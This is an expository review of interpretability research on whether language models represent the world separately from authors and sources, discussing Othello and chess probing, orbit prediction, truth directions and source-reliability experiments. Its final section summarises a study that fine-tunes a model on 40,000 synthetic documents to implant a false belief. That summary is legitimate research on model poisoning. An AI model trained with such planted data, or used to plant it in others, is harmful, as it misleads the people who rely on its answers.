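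Another of their experiments, in which the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, suggests that the divisions are not rigid. When Gemma 2 9B answered questions about which country a landmark is in, removing a format's own components reduced accuracy by 12 to 30 percent with written reasoning and by 20 to 72 percent without it. Removing another format's components reduced accuracy by 11 to 31 percent with written reasoning and by at most 8 percent without it. Written reasoning apparently lets a model use components that it would otherwise use only for other kinds of question.

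Elhelo and colleagues cite Blum and colleagues' work as a parallel case and consider it largely unsettled whether models share facts across languages. Languages and question formats are not authors. But if a model represents even the capital of France partly separately for different question formats, the single fact table in the 50-author example is an idealisation. A model may also partly separate facts between press releases, patients' letters and registry tables, since these are formats too.

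### Identical outputs from different representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue in general terms that good predictions may not imply a good internal representation. They call a representation fractured when it handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled when features that ought to be independent interfere with each other. They hypothesize that ordinary training towards a fixed objective tends to produce both faults. In the drug example, a fractured network would store a drug's effect separately for each journal. If the network were entangled, correcting its estimate of the drug's effect would also change its estimate of the sponsor's slant.

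Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour, so one image shows everything the network can do, and each neuron's activity can be displayed as an image too. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had bred such networks by repeatedly choosing pictures they liked, and one of the resulting networks drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent.

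The two pictures look the same, but the networks are very different inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or make an eye wink. In the trained network, the neurons show a patchwork with no symmetry until the final layer, and changing any weight distorts the picture.

Kumar and colleagues still found disorder when they combined the neurons in another way and when they moved the weights in random directions. These checks address the objection that the trained network might have tidy features spread across many neurons, which looking at single neurons would miss. They don't attribute the disorder only to gradient descent. In earlier work by Woolley and Stanley, an evolutionary algorithm set to reproduce a given picture also produced bloated networks. This suggests that aiming directly at a fixed target matters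 more than the method. In the skull's ancestry, by contrast, symmetry appeared long before anything that looked like a face.

Results from a network trained on one picture may not carry over to a language model. A network trained to reproduce a single skull gains nothing from representing symmetry if it has room to draw both halves separately, just as a large network has room for 50 separate fact tables. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might lead a network to represent symmetry once, and they leave that experiment to others. They also point out that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 no longer failed at this. They read the original failure as a sign of fracture, but the improvement could mean either that the newer model has a unified method or that it has more special-case fixes.

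Shai and colleagues reply to this paper in a single sentence, describing their results as a reason for the optimism that Kumar and colleagues question. The two sets of results don't really contradict each other, because the skull network had only one picture to fit, while Shai and colleagues' networks kept receiving new sequences in which the five hidden symbols combined in many different ways. Learning a separate rule for each combination would have been a poor way to lower the loss on those sequences.

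Another difference is that Shai and colleagues looked at where a network stores its estimates, while Kumar and colleagues looked at how a network computes its output. A network could store its estimate of a drug's effect in one place but compute it with many narrow rules, much as models that represent numbers on a helix may add them with a patchwork of neurons. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), a theoretical discussion of the hypothesis, adds that two representations can agree on all the observed data but respond differently to an intervention.

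### More than one way to separate

Later work has examined how to obtain a factored representation and what it is good for. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes an additional training loss that rewards the kind of regularity found in Picbreeder's neurons. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Lehman and Stanley, two of Kumar's co-authors, built networks by hand to compute the absolute value function, y = |x|, with a single weight setting the slope on both sides of zero. They compared these with networks that had learned the function from examples.

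They then repeatedly retrained both kinds on positive numbers only, first towards a different slope and then back. The hand-built networks stayed much more accurate on negative numbers, and picture-drawing networks from Picbreeder showed a similar advantage. This supports the claim that a factored representation is easier to update, although retraining could break even a hand-built network's symmetry when the new slope was too far from the old one.

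Lehman and Stanley also observe that the same data nearly always allow several equally plausible factored representations. Between −1 and 1, the function y = |x| is identical to one section of a repeating triangular wave. A network that represented it as a wave could be just as orderly, but would make different predictions outside that range.

The thermometer example has the same ambiguity. Both accounts of the readings separate temperatures from biases, and they differ only in whether a shared error counts as part of the temperatures or part of the biases. A network could likewise represent drugs, sponsors and journals separately and still store an exaggeration common to nearly all sources as part of the drugs' effects.

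## What probing studies show about models of the world

Of the three hidden causes, researchers have looked for the world most often. They usually pick a world whose exact state they know, such as a game board, a map or a simulated solar system. Then they check whether a network trained only to predict sequences represents that state in its activations.

### What a probe can establish

If a probe can read a variable from a network's activations, the activations contain that information. But the network may not have learned it in training, since the activations also carry the input, and a flexible probe might compute the variable from that. Researchers use two baselines to check for this. One is to train the same probe on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, so any accuracy comes from the input and the probe. The other is a control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced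 in 2019, where each word gets a random label and the probe is trained to predict those labels. A probe that does well on random labels can memorise, so its success on real ones is weak evidence that the network learned the variable.

Even a linear probe can memorise if it has few enough cases to fit. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) probed a network that represents each of 7,000 positions along an axis as a list of 768 numbers. They point out that a probe could have fitted even random lists if each list had been longer than 7,000 numbers.

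Neither baseline shows that the network uses the information, so researchers also need interventions.

### A board that the network never saw

The best-known experiments use Othello, a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must enclose a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the enclosed discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, now called OthelloGPT, to predict the next move from the list of earlier moves. Nobody gave it the rules or told it there was a board. According to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), the network has 25.3 million parameters and learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Because the moves are random, the network has no strategy to learn and can only predict which moves are legal. That depends on the colours of the discs already on the board.

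Li and colleagues could read the board accurately with a nonlinear probe but not with a linear one. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the linear probe was trained to classify discs as black or white, while the network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The table gives each method's best accuracy across layers.

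| Method | Squares read correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on a network with random weights | 37% |
| Guessing the most common state of each square | 62% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75% |
| Nonlinear probe for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

A disc that counts as "mine" is black on Black's turn and white on White's. A probe has to combine the disc's label with whose turn it is to convert one description into the other, and a linear probe can't do that. The same thing could happen with drug trials if the makers of drugs A and B each ran trials comparing the two. A network might represent whether the sponsor's drug won, and a linear probe for whether drug A won would then fail, even though the network contains the answer. So a failed probe may only mean that the researchers looked for the wrong variable.

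Li and colleagues also edited the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single direction to the activations at each layer. Over 1,000 test positions, the network's predictions averaged 0.10 errors relative to the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

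This is strong evidence that the network uses its representation of the board. The impossible positions never occurred in training, so the network can't have memorized them. The edits also changed one square without disturbing the rest of the board much, so the network's representations of the squares are at least roughly separate.

The result seems to hold for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello. They report that the models learned similar board features, and that these features could be matched to the real board without supervision, with up to 99 percent accuracy.

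### How OthelloGPT computes the board

A short program for Othello would keep a board in memory and update it after every move. OthelloGPT can't work this way because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, a transformer would need a layer for each move to make these updates one after another. OthelloGPT has 8 layers, and a game can last up to 60 moves.

Researchers who analysed the network's internals in 2024 found many narrow rules instead. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and later layers correct it when it is wrong. The researchers also found 610 neurons that respond very reliably to patterns that make one particular move legal, but switching off such neurons in the middle layers lowered the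 probability of the move by only about 1.5 percent on average. They could not rule out that the network also contains a more compact method. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) extends this work by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron's activity, so researchers don't have to find the rules by hand.

Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often has all the legal moves right at a layer where its representation of the board still contains errors. As the board fills up, a growing share of the empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. But editing the board representation still changed the predictions late in the game, so the network seems to use both the board and a simpler rule.

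OthelloGPT therefore uses a collection of heuristics to compute a model of its world. Many predictions use the same representation of a square, so the model doesn't need a separate one for each prediction, which is the advantage of a shared fact table. But the rules that fill in the table are far longer than they need to be.

### Places and dates in language models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map of the real world inside language models. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) summarises their findings on the Llama 2 models. A linear probe can read where a place is, or when something happened, from the activations. The probe still works when the prompt is reworded, and different kinds of entity share the same representation. Some single neurons also track location or time. The 2026 follow-up had no access to the models' inner layers,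 but it also found information about dates and places using only the embeddings that a model outputs for a text.

Word statistics could produce much of such a map. People tend to mention neighbouring cities together, and cities in one country share a language and a government. The map is still real, since the statistics have that pattern only because of where the cities are, but a network could acquire it without ever reasoning about distance or direction.

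Some evidence suggests that models use their maps. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an experiment on two language models in which researchers moved the activations for a city such as Tokyo towards or away from the values that matched its true coordinates. Moving them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, and moving them closer helped slightly. This is weaker evidence than the Othello edits, because many kinds of damage would lower accuracy. The evidence would be stronger if giving Tokyo coordinates in France made the model answer "France".

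The evidence on spatial reasoning is more mixed. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier work had found growing signs of structured representations in language models but had not explicitly found a full spatial world model. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) tested tasks about relative positions, orientation and coordinates. Its best linear probes explained only 37 to 40 percent of the variation in the relevant quantities. Replacing activations in the middle layers shifted the models' answers in the expected direction, but the features involved were mostly specific to one type of task. A model may therefore represent the location of a city such as Tokyo without having a general method for working out where things are.

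### Orbits without a law of gravity

The Othello probes found a representation of the board in a network doing the task it was trained on. A network that understands its world should also be able to use that understanding on a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Kepler could predict a planet's path because he had noticed that orbits are ellipses. Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses and also applied to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a transformer that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law.

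A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next positions in 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, from earlier positions encoded as tokens. In solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation.

They then applied what they call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some answers over others when several fit the examples. The researchers created 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples, in which the right answer depended only on the system's state, meaning its positions, velocities and masses. They trained a separate copy of the network further on each task and compared the copies' answers on new inputs. If the network relies on the state, inputs with similar states should get similar answers whatever the task, and inputs with very different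 states should not. Instead, inputs with similar states often got different answers, and inputs with very different states often got similar ones.

An ordinary probe can miss this kind of failure. When several variables can be read from the activations, the probe can't show which of them the network will rely on when it learns something new.

Vafa and colleagues also trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this is

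F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network's predictions were poor even for our own solar system. The researchers then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on the forces it predicted. They repeated the search on five samples and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was a cosine of a cosine of one of the masses and left out distance altogether. When they replaced the network with a simple method that looked up the most similar known states, the search recovered Newton's law all five times.

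The five formulas don't quite support their conclusion that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples contained the same network's predictions on the same test systems, so the differences between the formulas can't come from separate laws for separate galaxies. If no simple formula fits the predictions, a search may well find a different bad one each time. The results do show that the network had not learned to predict forces in any way that resembles Newton's law.

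The comparison with the look-up method is also less fair than it seems, because that method received the planets' masses. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, so the network could hardly have inferred those masses from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the further training. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, whose motions should reveal their masses. Symbolic regression again produced a wrong law, so missing information probably doesn't explain the whole failure.

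In a smaller experiment, three commercial language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also made mostly poor predictions. Each model saw a planet's positions and ten of the forces, with no hint that they were forces. These models have read about Newton's law many times, but that doesn't ensure they recognise when it applies.

### What next-move prediction preserves

Vafa and colleagues also ran their test on Othello, with tasks that assigned a random yes or no to each board. Players can reach the same board by making the same moves in a different order, and a network that bases its answers on the board should give the same answer for each order. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, their transformer previously trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one with the same design but no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71.

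A second score measures whether a network gives different answers for different boards. It fell from 0.84 without the earlier training to 0.62 with it, but this drop is harder to interpret because a network that represents the 64 squares separately will tend to treat two boards alike if they differ by only one disc. A network will therefore tend to score higher if it uses something closer to a joint representation, which treats every board as a separate case.

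The networks were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained a network further to output the whole board, its incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same moves as the correct ones. The original training had kept the distinctions that affect the next move and blurred some of the others. This makes sense because the network can always look back at the full list of moves, so it doesn't have to carry a complete board forward. Training a model to predict drug reports would likewise reward it for representing a drug's effects only to the extent that they change what people write.

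The same experiments gave some support to the idea of a world model. After learning to predict moves, the transformer learned to identify which colour had more discs with 96 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for one that started from scratch. It also did better on two other questions about the board. So what it had learned about Othello transferred to these tasks, even though it did poorly on the random ones.

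### Kepler or Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, a reply to the orbit experiment, Liu and colleagues argue that the failure came from three choices in the experiment's design rather than from transformers in general.

The first was to cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treat every bin as a separate token. Neighbouring bins start out with unrelated random embeddings, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe of the network Vafa and colleagues had released explained only 86 percent of the variation in the coordinates. A circular orbit came out as a few blurred clumps. Without accurate positions, the network had little chance of computing distances, let alone forces. In a simpler simulation, they found that the number of training tokens has to grow a little faster than the number of bins to keep the map equally good. By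 their formula, ten times as many bins need about 14 times as much data.

Giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers solved this, but small errors then built up from step to step until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training fixed that, and the new networks predicted orbits better than the ones that used bins.

These networks still didn't represent the force very well until Liu and colleagues changed how many past positions they could see. A planet's next position depends almost entirely on the last two and the sun's pull:

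next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The current and previous positions give the velocity, and the acceleration comes from gravity. A network given only two positions therefore has to compute the effect of gravity. One given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

Linear probes showed the difference expected from this reasoning. When the network saw two positions, a probe for the force explained about 99.9 percent of the variation, compared with 90 percent when it saw 100. A probe for the dimensions of the ellipse explained about 90 percent with two positions and 99.8 percent with 100.

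The evidence has limits. The sun's pull was the same in every simulation, so the force depended only on the planet's position, and two positions were also enough to determine the ellipse. That may be why each kind of network represented a good deal of the other's variables. Liu and colleagues used probes but didn't edit the network's representation of the force to see whether the predicted path would change, so they showed that the force is represented but not that the network uses it.

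Even so, the reply changes how the original failure should be interpreted. The network with the long context made better predictions than the Newtonian one, because fitting a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. The prediction loss therefore favoured the Keplerian solution. An ellipse describes the whole orbit, so it isn't a shallow heuristic, but it doesn't help with a new question about forces. The variables that a network represents depend on the context it is given and how its input is encoded, and the best predictor need not use the ones that a physicist would choose.

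### Following a chess game exactly

Part of the difficulty may be that some networks are bad at tracking any hidden state. Walker and Lyons (2026) measured this in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* with 10 million games from the website Lichess. Their networks read the moves and had to give the complete state after each one, including every piece, castling rights and the move counters. An answer with a single mistake counted as wrong.

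One study compared a transformer with three modern recurrent networks, which update a running summary after each move instead of looking back over the whole list of moves. With about 8 million parameters, the transformer got the full state of the game right 74 percent of the time in human games, while the recurrent networks got it right 97 to 99 percent of the time. At the largest size, between 35 and 43 million parameters, the difference in human games had almost disappeared.

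| Network | Human games | Random games cut to the same lengths | Random games at full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 97.4% | 72.9% |
| SLiCE | 99.95% | 96.6% | 73.5% |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99% | 99.0% | 81.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 98.7% | 61.2% |

The random games consist of legal moves chosen without a plan, so they soon reach positions that human players almost never see. Unfamiliar tokens can't explain the lower scores, because every individual move in these games also occurs in the training games. The scores stayed above 99.9 percent on positions absent from the training data, so the networks hadn't simply memorised the human games.

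Full-length random games are much harder. They average about 328 moves, compared with 69 in the human games. After 400 moves, the transformer almost never got the entire state right, though it still got 96 percent of the individual items right. Some of these errors are in the move counters rather than the positions of the pieces. Gated DeltaNet got the position of every piece right 87 percent of the time, but the move counters only 66 percent.

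The networks were trained on the correct state after every move, which a text predictor never gets. The benchmark therefore shows what these designs can track when they are explicitly trained to track it. It doesn't show whether they would learn as much from predicting the next move.

### The two heuristics views

The strong heuristics view, that a predictor contains only rules about sequences of tokens, can't account for OthelloGPT. Rules about which moves usually follow others don't apply to boards that legal play can't produce, but the edited network chose legal moves on such boards. A defender of the strong view could still say that Othello is too simple to reveal much about language. The evidence from maps and dates is the best reply, but few of those experiments changed a specific belief and got the answer that should follow from it.

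Most of the results fit the moderate view, which allows for both models of the world and simple rules. OthelloGPT represents the board but fills it in with local rules, and networks tend to blur differences between boards that don't affect the next move. The chess results are a little better than the moderate view would suggest. Random games are very unlike the games people play, yet the larger networks still got the full state right at least 96 percent of the time when the games were no longer than usual.

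These studies support the part of the argument about hidden causes that concerns the world. They also weaken the expectation that a network will find the shortest description of that world, since neither OthelloGPT's rules nor the orbit network's forces resemble one.

### Records without slanted witnesses

The records of all the games and orbits in these experiments are accurate and complete. Each game transcript lists every move in order, and nobody gains by misreporting one. Walker and Lyons describe chess as noiseless and fully observed. A reader who knew the rules could reconstruct the board from the transcript with certainty, so a network can do the same without estimating how reliable its source is.

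Walker and Lyons filtered the chess data by removing games shorter than ten full moves, but this left the relation between the moves and the board intact in every remaining game. A journal that rejects negative trials also leaves each published article unchanged, but it changes what the articles together imply about the drug. Karvonen found that a model trained on human games represents the players' skill as well as the board. Chess players differ in skill, as authors do, but even a weak player's moves show accurately where the pieces are.

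Language models learn about cities and dates from documents that have authors and have passed a publication filter. But hardly anyone has a reason to misreport where Tokyo is, so the sources agree, and finding a map inside a model can't show whether the model has separated the place from what people write about it. Probing for how a model represents disputed facts would test this better.

Othello could also provide a test. Suppose one scorekeeper records games accurately, another sometimes changes a move to make Black look stronger, and a club publishes only the games that Black won. Some false entries would be detectable because they would make a later move illegal, but others would leave a legal game. A probe could then test whether the model represents both the board the players saw and the board the transcript implies. In the experiments so far, these two boards are always the same.

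## Whether models represent the author apart from the facts

Records of human chess games contain information about the players as well as the board. Two people in the same position may choose different moves because one is stronger, so a network that predicts human moves can lower its loss by estimating skill. Chess is therefore a convenient place to check whether a network represents the world, here the position, separately from the skill of the players who wrote the transcript through their moves.

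### The board and the players

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small transformers on 16 million human games from Lichess. The transformers received the moves as plain text, one character at a time. The text did not include the rules of chess or the players' ratings.

Karvonen then trained linear probes for both causes. The board probe was trained to classify each square as empty or as holding one of the 12 kinds of piece. The skill probe was trained to classify a player's rating as below 1550 or above 2050, using the activations between turns 25 and 35.

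| Network | Squares read correctly | Skill group read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, 16 layers | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| Trained, 8 layers | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| Random weights, 16 layers | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| Random weights, 8 layers | 75.0% | 70.2% |

Leaving out the middle of the rating range makes the skill task easier, since most players in the data have ratings between 1550 and 1900. When Karvonen trained a probe to predict the rating itself, its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on a network with random weights. So the trained network represents the difference between strong and weak players, but the probe gives only a rough estimate of any one player's rating.

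In the larger network, the board probe worked best around layer 12 of 16 and the skill probe at the last layer. Karvonen guesses that the network computes the position and some candidate moves while separately estimating skill, and that the skill estimate then affects which move it picks. But the difference in layers doesn't show that the two representations are separate. One layer can carry both, and the most successful edits to the board and to the skill estimate used overlapping sets of layers.

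To edit the network's representation of the board, Karvonen chose a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, without changing the text. The edit raised the share of the larger network's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5 percent to 92 percent. But it also had side effects, and in one example, deleting a pawn made the network's representation of the other pawns less distinct.

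To get a vector for player skill, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding this vector to the larger network raised its win rate against a weak chess program only from 69.6 to 72.3 percent, while subtracting it cut the win rate to 11.9 percent. These rates count a draw as half a win. When each game began with 20 random moves, adding the vector raised the win rate much more, from 16.7 to 43.2 percent.

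Karvonen's explanation is that a game with 20 random moves looks like a game between bad players, so the network goes on to predict bad moves. The skill probe supports this, since it classified 99.4 percent of 4,000 such games as low-skill. The network could evidently find better moves than it was playing, and changing its estimate of the author's skill was enough to make it play many of them. This is hard to explain if the network has only a single blended sense of what usually comes next.

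Karvonen reports no direct test of how far the board and skill representations overlap. Such a test would compare the model's board representation before and after adding the skill vector, and its skill estimate before and after deleting a piece. More than 98 percent of moves stayed legal with the skill vector added, which is some indirect evidence that the vector didn't scramble the board representation. However, Karvonen chose the size of the edit to keep moves legal, and larger edits produced illegal moves and random characters.

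Chess is also an easy case for separating the author from the facts, because the transcript determines the position regardless of who is playing. Separation is harder when the author may be misreporting the facts.

### When one false claim predicts another

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why a text predictor might track an author's reliability. Earlier probing studies had found a direction in many models' activations that separates true statements from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues wanted to know why training would produce such a direction, since nobody labels the training text as true or false.

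The truth co-occurrence hypothesis holds that true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones. A document that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also claim that the Earth is flat. A predictor that detects the first falsehood can therefore assign a higher probability to the second.

A small calculation gives the size of the benefit. Suppose each document makes two claims. With probability p both are true, and otherwise the author draws both answers at random from a long list of N possibilities. A predictor that knows the facts and knows that the document is truthful needs no bits for the second claim. If it knows that the document is false, it needs log₂ N bits. If it doesn't know which kind of document it has, it needs about log₂(1/p) extra bits on a truthful document and log₂(1/(1 − p)) extra bits on a false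 one. The average extra cost is

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

This is 1 bit when half the documents are truthful and 0.08 bits when 99 percent are. The predictor can save nearly all of it by checking the first claim, because a random answer is rarely right.

The figure assumes that the two claims always match. If they don't always match, the saving is the mutual information between the truth of one claim and the truth of the other, which can be much smaller. In the 50-author example, a general estimate of truthfulness would mislead. Each author has two pet topics, so a false "yes" on one topic leaves only one pet topic among the other 19. The chance that this author is wrong about a fact from a different topic then falls from 5 percent to 2.6 percent. The hypothesis therefore depends on authors being unreliable across many subjects. A single truth direction would badly describe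 a drug company that exaggerates the effects of its own drug but gets everything else right.

### Facts first, truthfulness second

Ravfogel and colleagues built a toy model of this process. Each training example has four tokens that form two subject-attribute pairs, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". The network is a transformer with one attention layer, followed by a normalisation step that rescales the activations to a fixed length.

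When the network reaches the second subject, the attention layer mixes in information about the first subject and its attribute. The trained weights make these two contributions largely cancel if the attribute is correct, but a residue remains if it is wrong. The normalisation step then rescales the activations to a fixed length. A residue takes up part of that length and leaves less for the signal for the second subject's correct attribute, so the network predicts that attribute less confidently. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in this design a linear probe can separate true from false only after the normalisation.

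They also trained a version with 512 subjects and 512 attributes, in which 99 percent of the examples were true. Within the first 1,000 batches, the network had memorised the facts, and it predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even after a false first claim. At about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, a linear probe suddenly became able to tell true examples from false ones. At about the same time, the network became less confident after a false claim. This second phase began later when a larger share of the examples was true, and it did not occur when all of them were true.

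We would expect this order from the description-length calculation, since a network can't recognise an error until it has learned the facts. The design also keeps author and facts at least partly separate. A false first claim makes the prediction rely less on what the network has stored about the second subject, without erasing that information.

In this toy world, however, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with a subject, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment is therefore evidence that the model represents agreement with the corpus, and by that measure an error shared across documents would count as true.

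Small transformers trained on pairs of short factual sentences went through the same two phases. The evidence for Llama 3 8B, a full-sized model, is less direct. After two false sentences about which language someone speaks, the model gave the correct completion of the next sentence about 4.5 times less probability than after two true ones. Moving the activations from the average for false sentences towards the average for true ones raised that probability again. The hypothesis predicts both results, but a model that only continues the patterns in its prompt would also make more mistakes after false sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues present the toy model as one possible mechanism and don't claim that large models use it.

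### What "certain-false" marks

The argument depends on false statements clustering in real documents. As evidence, Ravfogel and colleagues use the 71,274 event mentions that annotators labelled as certain in an existing corpus. Of these, 2.09 percent were "certain-false". If mentions were independent, two from the same document would both be certain-false 0.044 percent of the time. The actual figure was 0.09 percent, about twice as high.

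These labels don't record whether a document is wrong. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) created the corpus in *MAVEN-FACT* and asked annotators to judge each event from the text, without outside knowledge. The labels combine how certain the text is with whether it affirms or denies the event. "Certain-false" therefore appears to mean that the document presents the event as not having happened. In the sentence "the government did not resign", the resignation would be certain-false even if the sentence is accurate. An invented event in a hoax would be certain-true if the hoax stated it plainly.

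The figures show that denials cluster. This is unsurprising, since an article about a cancelled tour, for example, will mention several concerts that never took place. This clustering is not evidence about whether false claims cluster.

Even taken at face value, the effect would be small. One certain-false mention raises the chance that another mention in the same document is certain-false from 2.1 to 4.3 percent. This correlation saves about 0.0003 bits per pair by the mutual information formula, whereas perfectly matched claims at the same rate would save 0.15 bits. A predictor could gather more from a long document with many claims, but this corpus doesn't come near the upper limit given by the H(p) figures.

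The premise may well still be true, since a website that publishes one conspiracy theory probably publishes others. Testing the premise would require a corpus with fact-checked claims.

### Truth or membership of a group

Ravfogel and colleagues' hypothesis simplifies an earlier one. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* proposes that truthful sources resemble one another both in style and in what they claim. A model could then learn a "truthful persona" from sources that are each reliable on different subjects, and apply it to subjects that some of them never wrote about. The toy model leaves out the stylistic cues, so the only sign that a document is truthful is its agreement with stored facts.

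The earlier work tested the idea on Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, with questions that invite common misconceptions. A linear probe given only the question predicted whether the answer would be truthful, with a score of about 65 percent. That is only slightly better than chance, and the question's wording may reveal a good deal about whether the answer will be truthful.

The next experiment fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on unrelated ones. Human judges rated 58 percent of its answers truthful, up from 32 percent. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions did not help, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain. But "no" is often the right answer in this test, and a model could learn that without any notion of truth. On a separate collection of misconceptions, the same fine-tuning raised truthfulness only from 54 to 59 percent,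 well within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered truthfulness on that collection to 31 percent, so the evidence for generalisation is clearer for untruthfulness than for truthfulness.

An experiment with artificial arithmetic addresses the question of separate causes more directly. Each operator symbol has two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true. Four named agents write equations. In one corpus, agents A and B mostly use the true meaning of every operator, while C and D mostly use the false one. In the other, each agent is truthful about a different set of operators, so there is no truthful group. The researchers trained a small transformer to predict the equations, then trained a probe on half of the operators to predict whether the transformer's answers would be true. The probe did better on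 the remaining operators when the corpus had a truthful group.

This is good evidence that a network can learn which group an author belongs to and use that knowledge across many facts, but weaker evidence that it learns which group is truthful. The researchers chose the true meanings at random, and C and D agree with each other about as consistently as A and B do, so the equations don't show which pair is truthful. A network that kept track of "A and B's side" and "C and D's side" would produce the same result.

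### Learning to trust a label

While learning, a model might also give more weight to claims from sources that have been right before. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters.

Researchers replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and trained a model on questions and answers about them, such as what "xyz" did for a living. They also trained it on definitions of the aliases, such as a statement that xyz is Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two meaningless strings of letters, which served as the name of its source. Definitions from the reliable source always agreed with the answers, and those from the unreliable source never did.

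In a second stage, the model was trained only on definitions of new aliases from both sources. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked about these aliases, the model used definitions from the reliable source more, although nothing in the second stage showed which source was reliable. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and was greater in larger ones. When each source was right half the time in the first stage, the model no longer distinguished between them.

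One result makes "trust" a doubtful description. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly who an alias stood for, it did better with definitions from a third source it had never seen before than with those from the reliable source. They could not explain this difference, which disappeared when they combined the two training stages into one.

They also applied a linear probe to the model's activations as it answered a question about an alias. The probe could not identify which source had defined the alias with the word order used in the main experiments, but it succeeded when the alias came before the source's name in the definition. So in the main experiments, the model probably doesn't retrieve a claim's source and then use it to determine whether to treat the claim as true.

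A more likely explanation is that the source changes how strongly the claim affects the weights. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that training on definitions from the reliable source pushed the weights in a direction closer to that of training on the matching answers than definitions from the unreliable source did. They could not establish why. In that case the model's beliefs would depend on the author, but the model would not store who the author was alongside the fact. If it later learned that a source was a fraud, it could not identify which claims to discard, whereas a reader who had stored facts and sources separately could.

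### Credible names on false documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that credibility had almost no effect in a more realistic setting. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other documents that all supported one false claim, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F. For many claims, the trained model used the falsehood in related tasks and defended it when challenged.

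To test the role of the source, the researchers rewrote the documents in four ways. One version attributed everything to well-known, credible people and institutions, another to believable fictional ones, and a third removed all affiliations. These three changes made no difference to how far the model adopted the claim. The fourth replaced technical language with everyday language, which lowered belief on some tests. The model might have been responding to the loss of authority, but the rewriting also made the documents more generic, and the test with the clearest drop used highly technical passages. Belief depended much more on whether the documents supported the claim clearly and agreed with one another.

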